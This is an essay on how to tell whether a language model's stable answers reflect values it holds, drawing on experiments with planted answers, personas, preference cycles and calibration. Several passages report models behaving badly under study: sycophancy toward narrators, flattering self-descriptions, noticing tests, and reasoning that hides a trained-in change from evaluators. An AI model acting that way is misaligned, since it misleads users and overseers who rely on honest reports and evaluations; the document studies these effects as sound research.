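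A model's own explanation of a change is weak evidence that the model had a good reason for it. In Stroganov's runs, Grok 4 added "health literacy" to a list in its system prompt and called the result "a genuine step forward". GPT-4o swapped adjectives and called the result a "remarkable evolution".

The content of the new information also matters. If the friend with the mediocre project is about to quit a job for it, honesty becomes more urgent, and if the friend has just been bereaved, kindness might reasonably come first. A model with a settled disposition could change its answer in both cases. The change is probably a revision if the same fact also changes the answer in a fresh context. If the answer changes only at the end of a long conversation, with or without the fact, the change is drift.

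## When a stable answer counts as a value the model holds

A researcher who has ruled out noise, layout and the pull of earlier answers will usually want to conclude that the model values honesty. Some studies come close to making this true by definition. *Do LLMs Have Values?*, for example, defines a model's values as the latent, stable structure of preferences that shows in its subjective judgments across contexts. The argument from answers to values has four steps:

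1. The model gives the same answer in fresh contexts.
2. The answer survives changes of wording and format.
3. The answer predicts what the model does.
4. So the model holds the value.

Experiments can test the first three. Many answers recur in fresh contexts but change when the format does, as Hung found for models' attitudes to their own situation. An answer could also pass both tests because the model learned a stock phrase in training, such as "Honesty matters most to me", and repeats it whenever the subject comes up. Checking the answer against the model's behaviour is meant to exclude such cases. Even then, whether the conclusion follows depends on what it takes to hold a value. A natural starting point is to treat a value as a kind of disposition.

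### Dispositions and their conditions

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a simple account of properties like fragility, in which an object is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if it would do it in those circumstances. On this account, a model is disposed to favour honesty over kindness if it would choose honesty when the two conflict.

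Philosophers' counterexamples to the simple account also apply to language models. A fragile glass packed in foam would not break if someone struck it, because the packing masks its fragility. Similarly, a system prompt instruction to comfort users may mask a model's preference for honesty. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break when struck if someone who hates styrofoam heard the sound and tore the dish apart. In the same way, a model that always picks option A mimics a preference for honesty when the honest answer is option A.

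The test can also change the thing tested. The philosopher David Lewis discusses such cases in *Finkish Dispositions*. A standard example is a dead wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever something is about to touch it. A model that recognised a research question and answered differently because of it would be similar. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) report a real example from training in *Strangers to Themselves*. They trained models on records of the models' own behaviour to make the models describe it more accurately, and the training changed the behaviour.

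Lewis looks for an intrinsic property that, if the object kept it long enough, would combine with the circumstances to cause the result. In a language model, the obvious candidate is the weights, which stay fixed while it answers. But Lewis's approach doesn't deal with masks, which prevent the result without removing the property, as when the packed glass keeps its molecular structure and still doesn't break.

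Another response is to require normal conditions, but it is hard to say what these are without making the claim trivial. "The model favours honesty unless something stops it" is true of every model. With a glass, we can recognise that foam packing interferes with its tendency to break. A language model always answers in some context, and developers train it to respond to that context. If a user asks for comfort after a bereavement and the model puts kindness first, the request has not interfered with its normal working. Removing the system prompt doesn't show what the model is like without a context, because an empty system prompt is also a context.

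The philosophers Manley and Wasserman propose that an object has a disposition if it would respond in the right way in a suitable proportion of cases. This suits language models, since it allows for degrees and occasional exceptions. But the proportion depends on which cases we count. Suppose a model favours honesty in 95% of conversations with a plain assistant prompt and in 30% of those where the prompt describes a comforting companion. If nine conversations in ten use the plain prompt, the model favours honesty 88.5% of the time. If half do, the figure is 62.5%, although the model hasn't changed. A researcher can choose one population of conversations, such as a month of real use, but the result then applies only to conversations like those.

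The conditions also depend on what we attribute the disposition to. If we attribute it to the weights, a system prompt is an outside circumstance, like the packing around the glass, but if we attribute it to the character that the system prompt creates, the prompt helps define that character.

### Model, conversation and persona

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare the entities that could count as a mind when someone talks to a language model. One is the model, meaning its architecture and weights. Another is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. A third is the persona, a coherent set of traits and values that the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours an entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory, which could continue even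 if the provider switched models halfway through. Each of these entities is also a candidate for what holds a value.

Suppose a model chooses honesty 99% of the time when its system prompt describes a blunt literary critic, however the researcher words the question, but half the time under other prompts. We can fairly say that the critic values honesty, but it would be misleading to say that the model does. A company that runs the model with a different prompt could not rely on the critic's answers.

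Experiments on models' internal states suggest that personas partly share a mechanism for evaluating options but favour different ones. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a utility to each task. They found a direction in the model's internal states that predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87. They could make the model choose a given task about 99% of the time by adding this direction to the states for that task and subtracting it from the states for the other.

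When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, its preferences correlated slightly negatively with the default assistant's (−0.15). The direction learned from the assistant still predicted the evil persona's preferences, but the correlation was only 0.24. Gilg and colleagues found no clear set of preferences common to all the personas. This makes it hard to attribute one set of values to the weights, but seven prompted personas are too few to rule out some common core.

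A persona can also last through a conversation because of traces left in the model's earlier replies. Beckmann and Butlin tested this with a conversation that had led Qwen3 32B to claim it was conscious. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered the stored internal states of its earlier replies without changing the text, and the model called itself a language model all ten times. So a persona's answers can be stable within a conversation but depend on stored states that a fresh context would remove.

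People who say that Claude values honesty usually mean the default assistant, as it appears across many conversations. That is a reasonable way to assign the value, but it means that a test under an unusual system prompt may show how easily another persona replaces the assistant's, rather than what the assistant values.

### Do stated preferences predict behaviour?

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They asked five unnamed frontier models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred, then observed the models in separate conversations that did not tell them to act on their preferences. Choosing between pairs and ranking 36 of the recipients in a single list gave nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

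| What the models did | Rank correlation with their stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advised a user which of two recipients to give to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divided $100,000 among the recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refused advice more often for less-preferred recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answered reading questions correctly to win a donation for a recipient | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, no clear link in two |
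| Refused reading questions more often for less-preferred recipients | 0.69 in one model, −0.54 in one, no clear link in one; two never refused |
| Completed research and hacking tasks to win a donation | No difference detected between the most and least preferred |

The models' advice on pairs matched their stated preferences more closely than the two methods of eliciting those preferences matched each other. The models may respond to "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" as almost the same question, in which case the advice mostly repeats the earlier answer. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own preferences. Still, giving advice is much of what a chatbot does, and a user who followed this advice would send money to the recipient the model preferred.

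The refusals are better evidence because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. But an organisation might both rank low and trigger refusals because it is controversial. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish causes.

The effects on the quality of the models' work were tiny. The model with the strongest link answered 89.5% of the reading questions correctly for its favourite recipients and 88.9% for its least favourite. The research and hacking tests could not have detected a difference that small, since they used only 69 tasks and ten recipients per model.

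A model that works equally hard for every charity may still prefer some of them. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness might suppress the preference, much as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. They also suggest that the preferences could be shallow associations that affect rankings and little else. Researchers could use suppression to explain away any negative result, so the explanation is convincing only if they can say in advance where the preference should appear. For example, it might appear in a task where being helpful leaves several options open.

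*Knowing But Not Doing* compares answers to a values questionnaire with choices among actions in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts. For each of ten models, the researchers correlated the questionnaire scores for ten values with how often the model chose actions expressing them. The average correlation was only 0.32. The models could usually tell which action expressed which value. When asked to pick the action that best fitted a named value, the four models tested were right 88.7% of the time.

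The correlation of 0.32 is very uncertain, despite the thousands of choices behind it, because it is calculated across only ten values. Its 95% confidence interval is about −0.39 to 0.79. Using ten models hardly narrows this, because their profiles of choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. The average choices of 47 human participants also correlated with the models' at 0.99. A likely reason for this agreement is that some of the ready-made actions were better advice than others. If the action written to express power is usually a bad idea, even a model that values power should avoid it. The human participants showed a similar gap between questionnaire and choices, with a correlation of 0.41, and few people would conclude from this that they have no values.

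Stated values might also predict behaviour without revealing anything specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 model configurations on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to users. They asked each model to predict how its behaviour would vary across situations, and compared the predictions with its measured rates.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
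|---|---|
| The model's description of itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| A question framed as a conflict between the model's stated values | 0.09 |
| The model's prediction about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", given the same items | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the same items | 0.35 |
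| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

In one test, a user objected after models answered factual questions correctly. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. Repeating the question would produce the same answer every time, but that answer doesn't help identify where the model is more likely to give in. Models also described themselves too favourably. On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, they estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

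These results make self-description poor evidence about a particular model, but they don't show that models lack values. A model could consistently favour honesty and still be bad at predicting when it will lie. A generic description can also be correct, since a value that all assistants share is still a value of each one. The results suggest a control for the donation study, which is to check whether one model's preferences predict another model's advice as well as they predict its own. If they do, the high correlations mostly reflect opinions the models share.

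Even a correct statement may not guide a model's next action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model moving through a simple grid reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway.

### Stable preferences that form a cycle

Stability is separate from coherence, the degree to which different answers fit together. Suppose a model chooses a person's mild happiness over saving an alligator, saving the alligator over the person's ordinary happiness, and ordinary happiness over mild happiness. It could give each answer twenty times out of twenty in fresh contexts, but the choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the three outcomes fits them.

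Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a test for such cycles in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a seven-rung "value ladder". A ladder about happiness runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of someone's life. When models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

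The researchers then compared every rung with 30 fixed alternatives, asking 20 times per pair with the order balanced. If a model chooses ordinary happiness over the alligator, it should be at least as likely to choose intense happiness. Its rate of choosing the ladder outcome should therefore never fall as the rungs rise. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-rung sequences met this condition. In the alligator comparison, a real example from the project page for *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 became less likely at two points to choose the person's happiness as that happiness grew.

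Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering raised its score from 41.3% to 58.6%, but reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, and that coherence doesn't simply emerge with capability.

But 59.5% is not the share of preferences that are free of cycles, because a sequence fails if the rate dips from 95% to 90%, even though the model prefers the ladder outcome at both rungs. As in the points game, chance can also produce a dip when a model is nearly undecided, though a temperature of zero and mostly lopsided choices reduce this noise. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that ignores the difference between rungs gets a flat curve and passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, at 80.1%, and unusually flat curves.

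The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested rarely chose in cycles, but most of the outcomes in that study differed far more than neighbouring rungs do. A model could rank very different outcomes consistently and still be erratic about small differences. The cycle rules out a consistent rate at which the model would trade human happiness for an alligator's life. It does not show that the model is indifferent to human happiness, since the same models chose more happiness over less almost every time.

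### Decisive answers and changes of mind

A model can't remove a cycle in its preferences without changing at least one answer, so a model that resolves the conflict will have lower retest agreement than one that keeps repeating the cycle. It would be odd to count this against the first model, because part of having values is being able to work out what they imply. The model's response to reasons should stay stable, so a revision is evidence of a settled disposition if it recurs in fresh contexts, but not if it depends only on who is speaking.

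Training can make a model's answers more stable without making them more independent of the speaker. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) worked at Google DeepMind with a small Gemma 4 model. They had the model write competing arguments about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels and judge them in pairs, and they trained it by rewarding the arguments it judged better. They then tested it on other collections of moral questions.

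| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever side told the story (moral sycophancy) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the reference moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

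The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but its moral sycophancy hardly changed. A sycophantic verdict can easily pass a retest. If the model sides with whichever spouse tells the story, it will give the same answer every time the researcher repeats the husband's version or the wife's. The researcher can see that the verdict depends on the narrator only by comparing the two versions.

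The fable scores measure whether the model's judgments match a reference answer. They matter less for deciding whether those judgments are the model's own, because a person can firmly hold a value that others consider mistaken.

Four well-chosen examples in the prompt reduced the order effect further, to 2.1%, without any training. Resistance to order is therefore easy to produce and shouldn't count for much by itself. The trained model's resistance also failed to carry over to another task. When it judged pairs of arguments written by people, its preference flipped with the order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, once per setting, but two variants of the training also produced steadier verdicts and persistent sycophancy.

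### The view that a value is only a pattern of choice

On a deflationary view, a value is just a robust pattern of choice. If a model reliably puts honesty before kindness, it values honesty, and there is no further fact about whether it really does. Beckmann and Butlin describe a related position, interpretationism, which says that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's superficialism similarly ties belief to stable patterns in outward behaviour and dispositions. These views fit how we treat other people, whose values we infer without examining their brains.

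Freedman and Toni (2026) give an example of such a pattern in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They had small models choose between two options that differed on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and estimated from each model's past choices how much weight it gave each attribute. The estimates predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute a model named as most important matched the one with the greatest estimated influence only 61.0% of the time. A deflationist can say that the model's priorities are in its choices, and that its stated reason is another piece of behaviour and a less reliable guide to them.

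But a limited set of choices fits many patterns, as the twenty answers about honesty did. Ajayi and colleagues similarly note that researchers can fit a utility function to almost any fixed set of choices. The pattern therefore has to predict new cases, and a deflationist must say which cases count and whose choices they are. This again requires naming the conditions and choosing between the model, the conversation and the persona.

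Critics also argue that what causes the pattern matters. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Two models might make identical choices in every test so far, one because it represents honest options as better and the other because it has learned which replies raters approve of. They could choose differently when honesty and approval conflict. The direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma is the kind of evidence these critics ask for, because it both predicts the model's choices and changes them.

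A deflationist can accept this and still say that internal evidence matters only because it helps predict further choices. That seems right for predicting behaviour, and it makes the deflationary view stricter than it first appears. Repeating a stock phrase about honesty isn't enough to count as valuing it, because the pattern must also hold when the model reviews a friend's manuscript or reports its own mistake.

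The disagreement is harder to settle when the question is whether a model has interests. Beckmann and Butlin cite an argument that an entity without some baseline of coherent values has no coherent interests, and so, it seems, nothing could benefit or harm it. On that argument, coherent choices are necessary for a model to matter morally. Nobody has shown that they are sufficient, so a deflationist who says a model values its own survival has not yet given a reason to think shutting it down would harm it.

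## An experiment that tells the three explanations apart

Researchers have mostly tested the effects of prompt layout and visible earlier answers separately, on different models and questions. A single experiment could test them together, and nearly all of its parts already exist.

### The conditions

For the baseline, the researcher asks each value question many times, each time in a new conversation, listing honesty first in half of them and kindness first in the rest. The researcher then repeats this with several other wordings and at least one other format, such as rating each option. The change of format comes from Hung.

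In the next conditions, the question appears twice in one conversation. The researcher writes the model's first answer, "honesty" in half of the conversations and "kindness" in the other half, and the model answers the question the second time. This step comes from Armstrong, who planted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer. Two controls come from Kumaran and colleagues, one that hides the earlier answer and one that attributes it to another model.

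The last control and the planted condition should differ only in attribution. *Who Flips?* (2026) did this by showing seven models an argument against their answer, either with no author named or with a clause saying that the model itself had produced it in an earlier session. All seven changed their answers more often when the argument was attributed to them, by 7.1 percentage points on average.

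The first answer also has to be written out in the conversation. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model told to "secretly choose" one of ten numbered options had not chosen any, and its later answers were spread across the ten. Once the model had actually chosen, its later preference matched that choice in about 99% of cases. This is close to a pure anchored habit, for options that gave the model little reason to prefer one over another.

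Planted answers also persist on moral questions. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) planted verdicts on both sides of 240 short moral stories and tested recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When the planted verdict was one a model seldom gave, the model returned to its usual side only 0.53 times as often as it would have if it had ignored the planted verdict. When the planted verdict came with a rationale, the figure fell to about 0.4. The two planted answers should therefore be equally long, and a single word each is simplest.

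A model might copy the letter "A" instead of repeating "honesty". Swapping the positions of the options between the two questions in half of the conversations would distinguish these cases.

In the last condition, the model answers over many rounds, each in a new conversation that shows it only its previous answer. Some of these chains start with the planted answer "honesty" and others with "kindness".

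| Explanation | Comparison that isolates it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Settled disposition | How often the model picks honesty in each order, wording and format, and after each planted answer | The value it favours changes in any of these conditions |
| Anchored habit | "Honesty" after a planted "honesty", minus "honesty" after a planted "kindness" | A difference close to zero |
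| Prompt artifact | "Honesty" when it is listed first, minus "honesty" when it is listed second, and the same for wordings and formats | Differences close to zero |

### An invented example

The following data are invented. Suppose a researcher collects 100 fresh answers in each order and 200 answers after each planted answer.

| Condition | Share picking "honesty" | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
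| Fresh context, honesty listed first | 80% | 4.0 points |
| Fresh context, honesty listed second | 60% | 4.9 points |
| Fresh context, average of the two | 70% | 3.2 points |
| "Honesty" planted as the model's own answer | 95% | 1.5 points |
| "Kindness" planted as the model's own answer | 25% | 3.1 points |

The standard error of a share p from n independent answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of a difference between two conditions is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The order effect is 20 points, with a standard error of 6.3, and the own-answer effect is 95 − 25 = 70 points, with a standard error of 3.4.

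If the researcher had just asked the question twice in one conversation, the model would have said "honesty" first 70% of the time and repeated it 95% of the time. It would have said "kindness" first 30% of the time and repeated it 75% of the time. Agreement within a conversation would be

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.89

Two independent fresh answers would match 58% of the time (0.70² + 0.30²). So 31 points of the 89% come from the model seeing its earlier answer.

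None of the three explanations is enough by itself. The model leans towards honesty in fresh contexts, but a planted "kindness" reverses the choice, so this lean isn't a settled disposition. A pure anchored habit would preserve both planted answers equally well, but the model keeps "honesty" 95% of the time and "kindness" 75%. The layout also matters. When honesty comes second, the model chooses it 60% of the time, which is only about two standard errors above an even split.

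The two planted answers have effects of nearly equal size on the odds of choosing honesty. Planting "honesty" multiplies the odds by about 8, and planting "kindness" divides them by 7. In percentage points, "honesty" raises the fresh rate by 25 and "kindness" lowers it by 45, because a rate of 70% has less room to rise than to fall.

The attribution control measures how much of the 70-point gap depends on labeling the answer as the model's own. Suppose the model picks honesty 78% of the time after seeing "honesty" labeled as another model's answer, and 60% after seeing "kindness" labeled that way. Seeing any answer then accounts for 18 points, and the label accounts for the other 52 (standard error 5.7). If the gap stayed at 70 points under both labels, the model would be following whatever answer was visible.

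The feedback condition tests whether these one-step figures predict the results over many steps. If the model sees only its latest answer, the chains should settle at 0.25 / (1 − 0.95 + 0.25), or 83% honesty, wherever they started. The gap between the two sets of chains should shrink to 70% of its previous size each round, leaving less than 3 points after ten rounds. If the gap lasted much longer, something else would be carrying the first answer forward, such as reasons the model wrote beside it.

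### Assigning the displayed answer at random

The experiment can show an own-answer effect where none exists if it takes the seemingly easier route of letting the model give its own first answer, then comparing the conversations that began with "honesty" with those that began with "kindness". Psychologists discovered why in their experiments on choice.

In a standard experiment, people rank a set of items, choose between two of them and rank the set again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. Since 1956, psychologists had taken this as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) pointed out that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change, because the first ranking measures preferences imperfectly. If someone ranks a Monet above a Van Gogh and then chooses the Van Gogh,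 they may well have preferred it all along, and the second ranking is likely to show this.

Chen and Risen tested the idea with 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice. Every student also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, and in that ranking the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one, on average. The other half chose after the second ranking, so their choice couldn't have affected it, yet the print they went on to choose had still gained 1.75 places. In a second study with 100 students, the figures were 1.94 and 0.94 (p = 0.06), which leaves room for a real effect of choosing, though a much smaller one than the usual method would show.

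Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the usual method must find a change even when preferences are stable. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is wrong as stated, though it holds in a particular case. One problem is that the proof treats the gap between two items' first ratings as the gap to expect later, but part of an observed gap is error, so it usually shrinks on a second measurement. Neither the experiments with the art prints nor the lesson for language models depends on the proof.

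In another invented example, a model picks honesty over kindness 95% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. Each question is asked twice in fresh contexts, so the model never sees its earlier answer and the own-answer effect is zero. The researcher pools the questions and groups the second answers by the first. A first answer of "honesty" is more likely to come from the 95% questions, so the second answer is "honesty" 79% of the time. After a first answer of "kindness", it is "honesty" only 49% of the time. Mixing the questions has produced a 30-point difference that looks like an own-answer effect.

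Even with a single question, grouping conversations by the model's first answer can create a false effect if the layout varies between conversations. With the 80% and 60% rates from the first example, and the same order kept for both answers in a conversation, that effect would be about 5 points. If every conversation used the same prompt, the first answer would be a random draw and grouping would not create a false effect. But if "kindness" was a rare answer, there would be few such conversations to compare. Choosing the planted answer by coin toss solves both problems, because the answer is then unrelated to the question, the layout or the model's preference, and each answer appears about equally often.

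The same mistake can make a model look sycophantic. Huang and Zhang took an answer that a model had given in only a few of its draws, placed it in the conversation, and then added a line from a user. Most of the models went back to their usual answer almost regardless of what the user said. Counting these reversals as deference to the user would mainly measure the model's original preference.

### How many questions and how many repetitions

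The standard errors in the first example describe one question. A claim about value questions in general also has to allow for differences between questions. If the researcher uses K questions and asks each one R times in each planted condition, the variance of the average own-answer effect is

τ²/K + σ²/(KR)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across questions, and σ² is the sampling variance of a single pair of answers. In the example, σ² = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.235. Suppose τ is 20 points, so that τ² is 0.04.

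| Questions | Repetitions per condition | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 4.6 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3.8 points |
| 120 | 10 | 2.3 points |
| 300 | 1 | 3.0 points |

Repeating the 30 questions ten times as often reduces the error by less than a fifth, while asking four times as many questions halves it. The last row has a smaller error than the first with no more answers. But with only one repetition per question, the researcher can't tell which questions the model answers inconsistently, and good questions take effort to write. If adding a new question takes c times as much effort as another repetition, the most efficient number of repetitions per question is √(cσ²/τ²), or about 24 for c = 100.

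The researcher can choose a sample size using a rule from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). The smallest effect that an experiment will detect 80% of the time, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is 2.8 standard errors. Thirty questions with ten repetitions could therefore detect an average own-answer effect of about 13 points. Detecting an effect of 5 points would take about 200 questions.

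Paraphrases don't count as separate questions. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and found that similarity among their answers multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three. When the variance triples, 180 paraphrases provide only as much information as 60 independent questions. Kaplan therefore resampled all six paraphrases of a question together when calculating confidence intervals. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends choosing the unit of analysis before collecting data, which prevents researchers from picking whichever unit gives the smaller error.

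### Calibrating the experiment

Kaplan's study is mainly about how to check a test of this kind before relying on it. Kaplan examined whether further training changes a model's dispositions, such as whether it turns down resources and access a task doesn't need, using two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The first check is a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 versions of the models, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points on the self-interest questions. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

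For the own-answer effect, the researcher could assign "honesty" or "kindness" by coin toss and then show "xx" in both cases. The two groups would get identical prompts, so a difference larger than expected by chance would point to a fault in the software or the analysis. The researcher should also collect data from the conditions in mixed order. Kaplan found that the unmodified Qwen's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so running one condition on Monday and another on Tuesday could create a small difference between them.

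A test also needs to respond when something has changed. Kaplan trained the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With Qwen's reasoning switched off, its rate of acceptable answers on the self-interest questions fell by 5 points when 25% of the training answers were harmful, 15 at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%, compared with a version trained only on correct advice. Outsiders often can't retrain a closed model, but they could add a system prompt that ranks kindness above honesty. This is a cruder check because nobody knows in advance how far the prompt should move the answers.

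Kaplan also separated the sources of noise. Another model scored the replies, and its inconsistencies accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability. Most of the rest came from the randomness of the tested models, so more questions would have helped more than a better scorer.

If an experiment finds no effect, the researcher should report how large an effect it could have missed. Kaplan gives the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. This range matters for testing the settled-disposition explanation, which predicts differences close to zero. Suppose a model picks honesty 70% of the time whichever answer the researcher plants. To have an 80% chance of showing that the own-answer effect on a single question is within 5 points of zero, the researcher would need about 1,440 answers in each condition. With 200 in each, the range would extend at least 7.5 points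 on either side of zero, even if the measured effect were exactly zero.

### Reasoning can hide a change

Kaplan's most important finding for the study of values is that reasoning before answering hid most of the induced change. Qwen trained at the 75% dose gave acceptable answers 30 points less often than the comparison version when both answered directly. With reasoning on, the same two models differed by 1.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. With reasoning on, a clear difference appeared only at the 90% dose, and even then it was about 9 points.

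Even when Kaplan capped the reasoning at 256 tokens, which usually cut the model off before it had finished, the difference at the 75% dose still fell from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots also appeared to hide some of the change, though that result is less certain.

One possible reason is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it. Reasoning may also bring back behavior the model learned in its original training. A ceiling explains part of the effect, because with reasoning on even the comparison version gave acceptable answers about 97% of the time, but it can't explain why a 30-point gap disappeared. Kaplan tested reasoning on only one small model, and larger ones may differ.

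A study of values should therefore run every condition with reasoning on and off, and report the setting and any limit on reasoning length. The own-answer effect could easily differ between the two settings. If it does, both figures describe the model's real behavior, since people use models both ways.

### Planted answers that the model notices

A model may realise that it didn't write the answer attributed to it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with simple preferences, such as indie versus blockbuster games. They kept only the questions on which a model gave the same answer across seven wordings, then planted text arguing for the opposite answer. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the planted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it appeared, and never disowned text it had written.

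When the planted text was a complete earlier turn, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual answer in 28% of cases while still saying that the turn was its own. Wang and colleagues treat this as resistance to planted text, but a settled disposition would also produce it, and they had selected questions on which the model's preferences were stable. An experiment on values should therefore record separately whether the model recognizes the planted text and whether it goes back to its usual answer. If the own-answer effect is much smaller in conversations where the model later disowns the planted answer, recognition is probably part of the reason, although these are also likely to be the questions on which the model is least inclined towards that answer.

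Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model recognised planted text. The researcher can reduce this problem by planting an answer the model gave in another conversation. In the invented example, 30% of fresh answers are "kindness", so there are plenty to use. A one-word "kindness" planted through an ordinary programming interface can be the same input as one the model wrote. This method doesn't work for questions where the model never gives the other answer, or for reasoning models whose interface stores a hidden record of the reasoning, because a planted answer would lack that record.

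The real first answer must not stay in the conversation either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), fifteen models made a choice and were then told they had chosen the other option, while their original reply remained visible. Six almost always caught the switch. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false choice only 1.5% of the time when its reply included reasoning, but 51.7% when the reply contained only the choice. Models also accepted false choices more often when their original preference was weak.

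Researchers should wait until the model has given its final answer before asking it about planted answers. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) starts its prompt with a warning that there is a 50% chance researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply. That warning suits a study of detection, but in a study of values it would give the model a reason to doubt every earlier answer.

### Recognised tests and missing answers

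A model may also recognise that the whole conversation is a test. Kaplan had two models rate how much the questions looked like a test, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. Questions that looked more like tests didn't show less change, which is mildly reassuring. However, Kaplan had no questions from real users for comparison.

Planting can make this problem worse in some conditions than in others. Kaplan put 100 exchanges about medicine before each question, written as if Qwen had given the answers itself. Qwen's reasoning mentioned being tested in 39% of cases when the planted advice was correct and 75% when it was harmful, compared with 11% to 15% for the unmodified model and the versions trained on medical advice. The harmful exchanges changed its answers about self-interest by no more than 2.5 points. Planted answers could still have an effect, because these exchanges were on a different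 topic and the model may have answered more carefully once it suspected a test. Counting mentions of being tested in every condition would at least reveal an imbalance.

The experiment takes more runs on closed models. Armstrong could read a model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" directly, but many providers hide them, which is why Kumaran and colleagues could not analyse o1-preview's confidence. The researcher then has to estimate each probability from repeated answers, which works poorly for rare answers. Huang and Zhang note that 21 identical answers are still compatible with a 13% chance of the other answer. A reasoning model needs repeated runs even when its probabilities are visible, because its reasoning can differ each time.

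Refusals and unfinished replies cause a different problem because their frequency depends on the condition, as Hung found when comparing formats. Kaplan's model ran out of tokens on 55 of 790 questions (7%) when the context contained harmful exchanges, but answered every question when it contained correct exchanges. The bound of 2.5 points therefore describes only the replies the model completed.

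The researcher can calculate how much the missing answers could change the results by assigning all of them first to one value and then to the other. Suppose the model in the invented example refuses 5% of the time after a planted "honesty" and 20% after a planted "kindness", and that honesty's shares of 95% and 25% count only the answers the model gave. Honesty's share of all attempts is then between 90% and 95% in the first condition and between 20% and 40% in the second. The own-answer effect is therefore between 50 and 75 points, which is still large. But the order effect of 20 points could shrink to 4 if the model refused 20% of the time when honesty was listed first and never when it was listed second.
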